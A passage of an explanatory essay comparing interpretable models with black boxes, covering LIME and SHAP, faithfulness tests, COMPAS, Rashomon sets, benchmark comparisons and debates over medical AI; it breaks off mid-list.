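ProPublica fitted its regression by hand, but developers more often use software. Two of the most popular methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME, outlined earlier, fits a small linear formula to the black box's predictions for similar cases and uses the formula's weights as the explanation. It makes thousands of these cases by changing the inputs at random, and counts those closest to the original most heavily.

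SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Here the payoff is the gap between the prediction for this case and the average prediction, and the players are the inputs. Take an invented model of school dropout whose average prediction is 20%. For one pupil it predicts 80%. With only the pupil's attendance filled in, it would predict 50%, and with only the grades, 30%. Attendance adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 40. Grades add 10 or 30, which averages 20. Together the two values account for the full 60-point gap. In general, for p inputs, the value of input j is

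φⱼ = (1/p!) × Σ [v(B ∪ {j}) − v(B)].

The sum runs over all p! orders of the inputs, B is the set of inputs that come before j in each order, and v is the model's average output when only the inputs in the brackets are filled in. The number of combinations grows quickly with p, so a common version called KernelSHAP estimates the values by regression.

A model needs a value for every input, so an input treated as "not filled in" needs a substitute. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes how KernelSHAP takes values from other people in a background dataset, while LIME changes each input independently. Both methods can create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of employment. The black box was not fitted to such cases, yet its output for them shapes the explanation. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates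 against real people but not artificial ones. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that such a model can fool both methods, as *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) recounts.

### What tests of LIME and SHAP have found

A convincing explanation may still be wrong about the model. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) distinguishes plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to a reader, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model works. A common test of faithfulness is to mask the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the prediction changes.

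The results vary widely between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied a faithfulness test to SHAP and LIME across many models of nearly equal accuracy. On Californian house prices, both methods failed in 6% of cases. On wine quality, SHAP failed in 26% and LIME in 20%. The study also measured whether explanations ranked the inputs correctly by importance, on a scale where random explanations score about 0 and perfect ones score 1. SHAP scored 0.63 on the housing data and 0.29 on the wine data, while LIME scored 0.71 and 0.31.

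Zhong and colleagues used a stricter test on three credit datasets. They treated each explanation as a rule and checked whether the model gave the same answer for everyone the rule covered. LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3%. The other methods had no false positives, but their explanations came directly from a model with known rules.

LIME's explanations can also change from one run to the next, because each run draws a new random sample. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of the method, lists this instability among LIME's main problems, along with linear formulas that fit the black box poorly. SHAP's results can depend on how the analyst records an input, for instance as an exact age or an age band.

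The two methods often disagree with each other and with other methods. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. They had no principled way to choose between the explanations.

SHAP and LIME can disagree about a prediction and both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose the risk a model predicts rises with age until 85 and then stays flat. For a patient of 90, SHAP will attribute much of the risk to age, because the patient is far older than average. LIME may give age almost no weight, because a year more or less doesn't change the prediction. A doctor who sees only one of these explanations could easily misread it.

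An explanation can also describe a model accurately and still be wrong about the world. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four inputs and fitted five kinds of model to them. All five predicted well, but their SHAP values differed, and in two of them the two least important inputs swapped ranks. If such a model decides loans, an applicant may want to know what the model does, while a regulator studying creditworthiness needs to know the true relationship.

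The tests also have faults. Masking an input can create the same kind of unnatural case that distorts the explanations, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) concludes that such tests are severely limited as measures of faithfulness. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) used four measures because earlier researchers had found that the measures disagree. The exact failure rates are therefore not very reliable. There is stronger evidence that LIME and SHAP provide real information about a black box but that an individual explanation can be badly wrong, because researchers have reached this general finding with different methods and data.

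### Explanations that leave too much out

Even a correct explanation may give the reader very little information. Rudin's example is a pair of heatmaps from a neural network for the same picture of a Siberian husky. The map for "husky" highlights much the same parts of the picture as the map for "transverse flute". The heatmaps show which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them. Developers often publish only the map for the correct answer, which can make both the map and the network look better than they are.

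Another popular kind of explanation tells people what would have changed the decision. A bank might tell a refused applicant that they would have qualified with $5,000 less debt and more savings. There may be many such changes, and the most useful is the one the applicant can make most easily. In an appendix, Rudin argues that the bank seldom knows which change is easiest, and that the easiest one may change as the applicant tries to follow the advice.

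For images, she proposes networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of earlier ones. Such a network might identify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These comparisons are the actual basis of the network's answer, which makes them more informative than a heatmap. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a reader may not know why it counts two throats as alike.

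### Outside facts and human error

COMPAS does not account for how serious the current offence is, so a judge has to consider that separately, along with anything else missing from the database. Rudin and colleagues argue in their 2020 reply that this is very hard when the judge doesn't know how much age or past offences contributed to the score. A judge who cannot tell how much a new drug treatment programme should lower the score may ignore the score or simply follow it. With a published points system, the judge could at least compare the programme with the points for one prior offence.

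The argument is sensible, but it relies on a prediction about how judges will behave, which only studies of people using models can test. It is also mostly an argument against secrecy. The company says that agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its variables and scoring. Defendants do not have that access, and in Wisconsin the reports that judges read before sentencing must include a warning that the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.

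For human error, Rudin offers a calculation. She takes COMPAS to need at least 130 inputs, and supposes that the people who enter them get each one wrong 1% of the time. The chance that a form contains no errors is 0.99 multiplied by itself 130 times, so the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

This assumes errors are independent, meaning a mistake in one answer doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Real mistakes may cluster, because a tired clerk or a mixed-up file can make many answers wrong at once. The average would still be 1.3 errors per form, but fewer forms would contain any. In the extreme case, 1% of forms would be wrong throughout and the rest would have no errors.

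The number of inputs is also in dispute. COMPAS's owner, equivant, wrote in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different critical study, that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items are used to assess what help people need. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 of the items. The two counts may be compatible, since the company combines several answers into one scale before calculating the score.

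| Inputs | Chance of at least one error at 1% each |
|---|---|
| 130 (Rudin's figure) | 73% |
| 26 (violence score, at most) | 23% |
| 6 (equivant's figure) | 6% |
| 3 (CORELS rule list) | 3% |

The argument's most striking number does not hold up, but its general point does, because fewer inputs still mean fewer errors. Yet each error may matter more in a small model. One wrong answer among 130 might barely change a score, while miscounting a 30-year-old's prior offences as three instead of four reverses the rule list's prediction. Transparency does not prevent such mistakes. Angelino and colleagues mention that officials have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a fully published score with nine factors, in serious criminal cases. But a defendant's lawyer can check a published score and correct it before the judge decides.

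### Can an approximate explanation still be useful?

An explanation that is right about a black box most of the time could help someone find faults in the model, just as Newton's laws help engineers build bridges even though they are not exactly true. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes this practical view and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of testing and debugging a model. In the chest X-ray study, for example, heatmaps drew the researchers' attention to the metal marker in the corner of the image. Rudin herself writes that "even an explainable model" would have exposed the network's reliance on such clues.

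Judging by her paper, Rudin would probably accept the comparison with science as a case for useful approximations. But she would call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends", so that nobody mistakes them for the reasons behind a decision. The comparison also has an important flaw. Physicists approximate nature because they have no exact copy of it to consult, but people build black boxes and could often have built a readable model instead. Engineers also know roughly when Newton's laws fail, whereas a defendant given a LIME explanation cannot tell whether it is a bad one.

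This reply is convincing when someone uses the explanation to justify a decision about one person. It is weaker when a developer is looking for faults, because a misleading clue then wastes some time and a good one may prevent harm. The reply also depends on the claim about accuracy, because if no readable model is nearly as accurate as the black box, an approximate explanation may be the best available.

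### The two mandates

Rudin also blames incentives. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air quality estimates from a proprietary model by the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air good and ideal for outdoor activities while other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Google had replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index, which was free and, in Rudin's view, would have been reliable.

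People noticed the error by looking at other models and at their cars, but because the model was secret, nobody outside the company could find the cause. We therefore can't tell whether a readable model would have avoided the error. Rudin objects that a company can profit from such predictions without suffering the consequences when they are wrong, and that it has little reason to sell a simple model that customers could copy.

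Rudin therefore puts forward two possible mandates:

- In some high-stakes uses, "no black box should be deployed" if an interpretable model performs equally well.
- Organisations that introduce black box models would have to "report the accuracy of interpretable modeling methods".

Neither of Rudin's proposed rules would ban black boxes outright. Under the stronger rule, a company could still sell one if no interpretable model performed as well. Rudin also suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they release to the public. She concedes that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from work that benefits society. The rule also leaves open which decisions count, how to measure performance, and who must search for the interpretable alternative. A regulator can prove that such a model exists by producing one, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

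The weaker rule makes the seller look for an interpretable alternative, but a company that wants to sell a black box has an incentive to build a poor one for comparison. Rudin complains that researchers do something similar when they tune their own methods carefully and competing ones badly. She expects the risk of public criticism to keep companies careful, which requires that outsiders can get the data and try to build a better model.

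Since Rudin wrote, equivant has begun selling COMPAS-R, a revised version of its tool with fewer items. On its *Risk Needs Assessments* page, the company advertises the scoring as "point-additive" and "transparent". Rudin had seen no clear way to make money from a simple, transparent model. COMPAS-R is evidence against that pessimism, but it supports her view that the secrecy was unnecessary.

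## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

A good interpretable model usually predicts about as well as a black box when the data is a table of meaningful facts, such as a loan applicant's debts or a pupil's attendance. Black boxes are often clearly better with images, sound and free text. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and supports this with a mathematical argument and test results. The mathematical argument also helps to show where a trade-off should appear.

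### Many models that are almost equally good

In the 1950 film *Rashomon*, four people give conflicting accounts of the same killing. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for a pattern he often saw in data, where many quite different models fit the same cases about equally well. Researchers now call such a group of models a Rashomon set. In essence, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

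R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}.

F is the class of models being considered, L(f) is the average error of model f on past cases, f* is the model in F with the smallest average error, and ε is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best decision tree in a class gets 28% of cases wrong and ε is 0.02, the Rashomon set contains every tree in the class that gets at most 30% wrong. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives one to three percentage points of accuracy as a typical tolerance.

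The credit-scoring company FICO released a set of loan records for a 2018 competition on explaining black-box models. The organisers thought that no interpretable model could be accurate enough. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, fitted seven kinds of model to the records to predict who would default. Accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, and the most accurate was an interpretable model that combines several small additive scores. A single decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%. Most of the differences in accuracy between models were no larger than the variation between test groups, about two percentage points.

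The models had similar scores but relied on the inputs to different degrees. The last three columns of the table show how much each model's error rose after the researchers scrambled one input, which indicates how heavily the model relies on that input.

| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk score | Recent credit enquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (black box) | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
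| Support vector machine (black box) | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The logistic regression relies heavily on the share of the credit limit in use to predict default, but the additive model does at least as well while hardly using it. Someone who read only the logistic regression would conclude that this share is vital for prediction. People can see how a readable model makes its predictions, but those relationships may not match how the world works.

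### Why a simple model is probably among them

Semenova, Rudin and Parr compare a complicated class of models with a simpler class inside it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every good complicated model has a simple model close to it, meaning one with nearly the same predictions.
2. A small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its error.
3. If the Rashomon set is large, it has room for many separate neighbourhoods in which every model is good.
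4. Each neighbourhood contains at least one simple model, so there are at least as many good simple models as there are neighbourhoods.

The first two steps are assumptions, often reasonable ones. Suppose a risk rises smoothly with age from 10% to 50%. A model with only four steps, at 15%, 25%, 35% and 45%, stays within five percentage points of that curve. In general, N steps can stay within (M − m)/(2N) of any curve that runs between m and M.

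The paper also has a version that relies on chance. Imagine that the simple class is a random sample of k models from the complicated class, and that a share r of the complicated class is good. The chance that the sample contains at least one good model is about

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

With 500 simple models, the chance that at least one is good is 99.3% if one complicated model in 100 is good, but only 5% if one in 10,000 is. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models at random, and good models are usually far rarer than one in 10,000. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) mention in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that even a large Rashomon set may be around 10⁻³⁷% of its class. A random sample would almost certainly miss a set that small. The argument therefore depends on simple models lying close to the good complicated ones, as in the example of the steps.

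### Why noisy outcomes help simple models

An outcome is noisy if it can differ between people with identical inputs. For example, whether someone is arrested again within two years may depend on whether they happen to find a job, which no record could show in advance.

Noise in the outcomes makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose a model gets a share e of cases wrong, and chance then reverses each outcome with probability ρ. The model's expected error becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e, so the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. If one model is wrong 10% of the time and another 14%, randomly reversing a fifth of the outcomes raises their expected errors to 26% and 28.4%. With a tolerance of three percentage points, this brings the worse model into the Rashomon set.

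*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds the behaviour of analysts to the explanation. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so a model that fits past cases well is more likely to predict new ones poorly. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out cases and switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction of the models is good. The researchers confirmed this increase in the fraction of good models on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets and found that the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

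### Where the argument fails

If a complicated rule determines every outcome without noise, the Rashomon set can be tiny and may contain no simple model. Rudin and colleagues use this to explain a weakness of post-hoc explanations. A black box always gives the same prediction for the same inputs, so its predictions contain no noise. A simple imitation of it will therefore usually lose accuracy, even when a simple model fitted to the real outcomes would lose none.

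Noise also depends on which inputs the records contain, so a complicated model may gain an advantage once an agency collects better data.

Analysts can also rarely check the theorem's assumptions. One version concerns error on all future cases, which nobody can observe, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr concede that most of the other conditions are hard to verify too. They suggest comparing several very different methods on held-out cases instead. If the methods score about the same, the Rashomon set may be large, and it's worth looking for an interpretable model.

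In these theorems, a "simple" model is one from a smaller or less flexible class of models, and a model from such a class may still be too complicated for a person to read.

Finally, an analyst may fail to find a good simple model even when one exists. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin argues that Breiman believed in the trade-off partly because he was thinking of linear models and of trees from CART, a program he helped to create in 1984. CART adds one split at a time instead of searching for the best whole tree. Later programs do search for the best tree, and experiments with them show that CART's trees rarely belong to the Rashomon set. A comparison whose only interpretable model is a CART tree or a linear model is therefore likely to exaggerate how much accuracy interpretable models give up.

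### Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person

Suppose two models each make 28 mistakes about the same 100 loan applicants. They agree about everyone if they make the same mistakes, but disagree about 56 people if their mistakes never overlap. In the second case, accuracy alone gives the bank no reason to prefer either model.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues derive a ceiling on this disagreement. If the best model has error e, the average share of cases on which the good models' sets of predictions differ is at most

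2(e + ε)(1 − e − ε) + 2ε.

With a tolerance of 0.02, the ceiling on disagreement is 17% when the best model is wrong 5% of the time and 46% when it is wrong 28% of the time. Actual disagreement may be much lower, but in the experiments it tended to rise with noise in most datasets. So the conditions under which a good simple model is likely to exist also leave more room for arbitrary decisions about individuals.

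Interpretability does not remove this problem. An applicant refused a loan under one readable tree, for a clear and true reason, might have got it under another that is just as accurate. Which tree is used may depend on something as small and arbitrary as the random number that starts the fitting program. Hsu and colleagues point out that organisations routinely produce many near-equal models during development, whenever they try different settings or leave out some of the inputs.

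Among equally accurate models, an agency can also pick the one that treats groups most fairly, or one in which an extra prior offence never lowers the predicted risk. For some kinds of model, software can now list the good ones, and one interactive tool displays the 1,365 best small trees for the Broward County arrest data. Heile and colleagues describe a tool that finds nearly all the good trees much faster than earlier programs.

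The agency can also use such a list to look up the lowest and highest predictions that any good model gives for one person. A wide range is a sign that the data do not settle that person's case, which a single model's probability would not show. However, Hsu and colleagues found that each additional model published makes it easier for an outsider to reconstruct the data behind the models.

### What large comparisons have found

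In theory, a good interpretable model is likely under certain conditions, but only testing can show how often one can be found in practice. Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and colleagues compared black boxes with small rule sets, trees and linear models on nearly 100 standard datasets, on subjects such as medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. For almost 70% of the datasets, the simpler models were no less accurate, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a summary by members of the team. The test was demanding because the simpler models had to be small enough to take in at once. They were less accurate than the black boxes on the remaining datasets, about three in ten.

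GAMs are more flexible than short rule lists, so they should be more accurate. Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of GAM against five black-box models on 20 datasets and found the GAMs competitive.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2026) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both methods, on 430 datasets in all. The original researchers judged neural networks better on 27% of the datasets, generalised additive models (GAMs) better on 19% and the two equal on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because they were promoting a third method. Doohan, Kook and Burke therefore compared the reported scores directly, using the ratio of the two models' errors, and found no consistent winner. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more inputs, but this advantage shrank over the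 years.

The review is better evidence about everyday practice than about the best that black boxes can do. Half of the datasets with a known size had 1,400 cases or fewer. Of the neural networks with a reported depth, 70% had a single hidden layer, which is small by modern standards. Results also varied far more between papers than within them, so the analysts' skill and choices may have mattered more than the type of model.

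*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compares an interpretable model with stronger rivals. The researchers built a GAM with terms for pairs of inputs and ran it on 300 datasets that already had results from about 30 other methods. Without any tuning, it ranked 7th of 32 in both kinds of classification task and 11th of 29 in predicting quantities. They describe this as the top third, though 11th of 29 is just outside it. Several black boxes still ranked higher, but rankings don't measure the size of the gap.

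They also tested what happens when new cases differ from old ones. A search program removed from each dataset a connected region chosen to be hard to predict from the remaining data. The researchers fitted their GAM and LightGBM, a leading black box that adds up many decision trees, to the remaining cases and tested both on the missing region. They measured performance by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. On 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison, the GAM's R² fell less than LightGBM's. The average difference was 0.25, but two datasets contributed more than half of the total difference, and the median was about 0.12.

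This is encouraging for anyone who has to use a model in a new place, but the shifts were artificial, and they changed only which inputs occurred, not how inputs related to outcomes. The X-ray network that learned to recognise hospitals failed because a relationship in its data did not hold elsewhere, and this experiment did not test for that kind of failure.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well anyone could predict the course of individual lives. They gave 160 teams thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. In the results, reported in 2020, the best entries accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth in outcomes such as eviction. They were only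 slightly more accurate than regressions with four inputs chosen by an expert. When even the best model predicts so little, a complicated model can't be much more accurate than a simple one.

### When readability itself has a price

Modern GAMs get some of their accuracy from terms for pairs of inputs, and with 20 inputs, a model like the one in the 300-dataset test has 190 possible pairs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces such models fit are often too irregular to interpret or to check against expert knowledge. His alternative adds up a handful of smooth hills and valleys, each depending on at most two inputs. The table compares a version with 15 such terms to two GAMs from a widely used program, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Lower values are better in the first two columns, and higher values in the last two.

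| Model | Bike hire (error) | House prices (error) | Income (AUC) | Diabetes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, one curve per input | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| Koike's model, 15 simple terms | 66.0 | 0.589 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pair terms | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.929 | 0.831 |

The easily read curves lose almost no accuracy on income and diabetes, but they double the error on bike hire. This is probably because the effect of one input on bike hire depends heavily on another. For example, the morning rush happens only on working days. Koike's model recovers much of the lost accuracy and is still fairly easy to read, but its error is a third higher than that of the EBM with pair terms. So even on a table of meaningful inputs, and even among models that researchers call interpretable, choosing one that is easier to read can mean losing a lot of accuracy.

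### Foundation models for tables

Most of these comparisons used black boxes fitted separately to each dataset. A tabular foundation model is instead one large neural network that its developers train in advance on a huge number of tables. A user gives it the past cases along with the new ones, and it predicts the new outcomes without further fitting. The best known is TabPFN, whose training tables were all artificial. Its second version handles up to 10,000 cases, and version 2.5 handles 50,000.

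In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) ranked TabPFN against five other methods for predicting a quantity. They used small datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 cases and 10 inputs. A rank of 1 would mean coming first on every dataset.

| Model | Average rank (by absolute error) |
|---|---|
| TabPFN (black box) | 1.63 |
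| EBM with four interaction terms | 2.26 |
| XGBoost (black box) | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| PyGAM with four interaction terms | 4.65 |
| Decision tree | 4.78 |

TabPFN was the most accurate, which suggests that interpretable models now give up some accuracy on small tables. The ranks do not show how much, because a model can come first on every dataset by a trivial margin. The EBM beat XGBoost, which was for years a standard choice for accuracy. PyGAM, another program for fitting GAMs, did worse than plain linear regression, so the choice of software matters a good deal.

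The EBM in this test also included four terms derived from the black box. The researchers fitted TabPFN, used a post-hoc method to find which inputs it seemed to combine, and added the four most frequent combinations to the EBM. People can still read the finished EBM because TabPFN plays no part in its predictions. If an explanation of TabPFN is wrong, the EBM gains a useless term and may lose some accuracy, but nobody receives a false reason for a decision.

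### Images, text and physical fields

Rudin divides prediction problems into noisy and non-noisy ones. Predicting re-arrest is noisy, whereas detecting a chair in a picture is not, because the correct answer for a given picture is always the same. She writes that the enormous neural networks that dominate work on images and language "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. TabPFN's first place is some evidence that this isn't a general rule for tabular data, but the evidence isn't strong while the size of its lead is unclear.

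Noise is only part of the explanation. Rudin and colleagues mention that almost any method can read clearly separated handwritten digits, a task with hardly any noise. Most images are hard for an interpretable model because a single pixel means so little. A GAM would need a curve for each pixel, but a chair can appear anywhere in the picture. Words also depend on their neighbours for meaning, and so do readings from a physical field, such as the winds and pressures that hurricane models use.

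Analysts can sometimes get around this by first turning the raw data into meaningful variables, as the Con Edison team did with its trouble tickets. For tasks such as face recognition, a black box may be the only workable choice, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Rudin and colleagues want interpretable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, but they would accept a black box if it is never wrong, if nobody needs a reason for its output, or if building an interpretable model is impractical.

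### Why one percentage point can matter

Researchers often call two models equivalent when their scores differ by a point or so. For a large public programme, that can be many people. Suppose an employment agency has 25,000 training places and wants to give them to jobseekers who would otherwise be out of work for a year. The share of selected people who really are in that position is called the model's precision. If an interpretable model has a precision of 40% and a black box 41%, then:

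- the interpretable model gives places to 10,000 people in the target group;
- the black box gives places to 10,250.

Each time the agency fills its places, choosing the interpretable model would leave out 250 people the programme was meant for. A tolerance of three points, at the upper end of what researchers typically use to define a Rashomon set, would correspond to 750 people.

Most tests are too small to detect such a gap. If a model selects 500 people in a test and its true precision is 40%, chance typically moves the measured precision by about 2.2 percentage points. Testing both models on the same people reduces this noise somewhat, because they will select many of the same individuals. Still, on a dataset of 1,400 cases, "no loss of accuracy" often means that any loss was too small to detect. For the same reason, the interpretable model may be the better one.

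An agency can't determine how much accuracy it would give up from averages over hundreds of datasets. Rudin and colleagues recommend fitting black boxes first to find the achievable accuracy, then trying to match it with up-to-date interpretable methods. If the agency does this with enough of its own records, it can estimate the gap as a number of people instead of in percentage points. The 250 people count as a loss only if the training would have helped them, which neither model predicts. The agency also has to weigh them against the people a hidden fault could harm, like the asthmatic patients whom the pneumonia networks would have sent home.

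## When is a black box the better choice?

Sometimes no readable model predicts nearly as well as the best black box. Many doctors and philosophers think an agency should then use the black box, provided that careful tests show it works. They often point to medicine, where people have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. A newer test of the idea began in 2025, when US hurricane forecasters started using a neural network that predicts storms very well, although its developers do not fully understand why.

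### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in 2019 to argue that it matters more whether a predictive model works than how. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Theories about disease are often incomplete or wrong.
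2. A treatment with a convincing theory behind it may therefore fail, while one that nobody can explain may succeed.
3. Trials can show which treatments work, whether or not anyone knows why.
4. The same is true of predictive models, so doctors should judge a model by how well it does a specific task.

Convincing theories have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong.

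London also draws a different lesson from the asthma pattern in the pneumonia study. He argues that the mistake was to expect a model trained on patients who received the usual care to show who could safely go without it. He would allow a model only for the exact task it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also warns that when people can read a model, they may be tempted to mistake its patterns for causes.

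This describes the mistake well, but someone still has to notice it. Reading a model exposed it before anyone was harmed. A trial might have done so too, but only by sending asthmatic patients home.

The comparison with drugs also assumes that models go through similar trials. In *Beware Explanations From AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues point out that most medical AI devices had reached the US market by a route that usually requires no clinical trial. The maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. And unlike a drug, which is the same substance in every hospital, a model can receive different inputs from one place to the next. Epic's first sepsis model did well at three test sites but poorly in Michigan.

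Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023) that the comparison is a powerful argument against banning black boxes altogether, but argue that interpretable models may still have advantages that justify preferring them.

### Testing instead of explaining

Babic and colleagues agree with much of Rudin's case against post-hoc explanations. They say such explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", which only feels like insight into the black box. Two scans that differ by a few pixels can produce quite different explanations. An explanation that is only approximately right may also mislead people investigating an accident.

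Rudin concludes that developers should build readable models. Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop asking for explanations of black boxes and, at least for riskier devices, put more weight on clinical trials that measure how well a device performs when its intended users operate it. Many doctors already know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and reasonably rely on the regulator's approval. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also doubt that current explanation methods can create trust or reduce bias when doctors make decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, both on held-out cases and at other hospitals.

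Babic and colleagues accept that complex models may add little when the data consist of a few well-structured patient records. Their disagreement with Rudin mostly concerns images, genetic sequences and similar data. One of their examples is a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat from electrical recordings of the heart.

They also make an exception. If a hospital had too few dialysis machines and used a model of kidney damage to decide who gets one, they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate, because patients competing for a scarce treatment should be able to see the rules in advance. Many government uses of predictive models resemble the dialysis case more than the heartbeat case, because an agency that allocates training places or school support is also deciding who goes without.

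Validation also has a limit, because it measures performance over many patients. A trial may show that a model is right about 95% of them without showing whether the next patient is among the other 5%. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions. That is possible, and trials can test it by giving doctors the same predictions with and without explanations.

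### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

A judge who refuses bail gives reasons, but nobody expects the judge to explain what happened in their brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that asking for more from a machine is a double standard. People are often wrong about their own motives. A loan officer may warm to an applicant who is well dressed, then sincerely cite the applicant's finances as the reason for approving the loan.

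Zerilli and colleagues build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations in terms of physics, design, and beliefs and desires. To explain why Mary stays home on Saturday night, we say she is saving for a house, and describing her neurons would not help. They think explanations of algorithms should likewise give the main reasons for a decision and leave out the inner workings. They support a legal right to such an explanation. But they object to a 2018 UK House of Lords committee report that suggested delaying some uses of neural networks until developers could fully explain the networks' decisions. In their view, a delay would keep the technology out of the fields that have the most to gain.

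Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think the double standard feels natural because people mistakenly believe they understand how other people make decisions (reported in Young, 2022).

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard of transparency for machines than for people. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A sensor on the Boeing 737 Max sent a false reading, which led an automatic system to push the aircraft's nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. An explanation in terms of reasons, such as that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it, would not have helped them.

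Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than a brain. Designers are therefore more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person does, and should meet a higher standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat this higher standard as a default that the benefits of a powerful but opaque system might override.

The crash shows why design matters, but it is less helpful for judging neural networks. Engineers could understand the aircraft's reliance on one sensor once they looked, whereas they can look at every number in a large neural network and still not know why it made a prediction. Making the system easier to understand may mean replacing it with a less accurate one, and we can't judge from the crash whether that is worthwhile.

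In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill gives another reason for treating machines differently. Human thinking is opaque in much the same way in everyone, and we have long experience of how it goes wrong. AI systems vary widely and change quickly, so they may fail, or discriminate, in ways that nobody has learned to expect. The X-ray network that recognised hospitals is an example, since a tired radiologist may miss pneumonia but is very unlikely to diagnose it from the metal marker in the corner of the image.

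Unfamiliar errors are a reason for closer scrutiny, but not necessarily for a readable model. In the X-ray case, testing at outside hospitals revealed the problem. A model is also much easier to test than a judge, because an agency can run it on thousands of old cases and change one input at a time. A reasonable standard would require equally good evidence that a person or a model decides well, even if the evidence takes different forms.

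### Who pays for a less accurate model?

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have cancer, and a black box would detect 900 cases while a readable model would detect 870. Choosing the readable model would mean missing 30 more cancers, although nobody would know which patients the black box would have found. Some members of the public seem to share London's priorities. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less likely to favour interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

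Hatherley and colleagues reply that detecting a disease does not help a patient unless someone acts on the result. Doctors may ignore a system that they don't understand, even one with a good record. If doctors follow up 95% of the readable model's correct alerts but only 85% of the black box's, then:

- the readable model leads to treatment for 870 × 0.95 ≈ 827 people;
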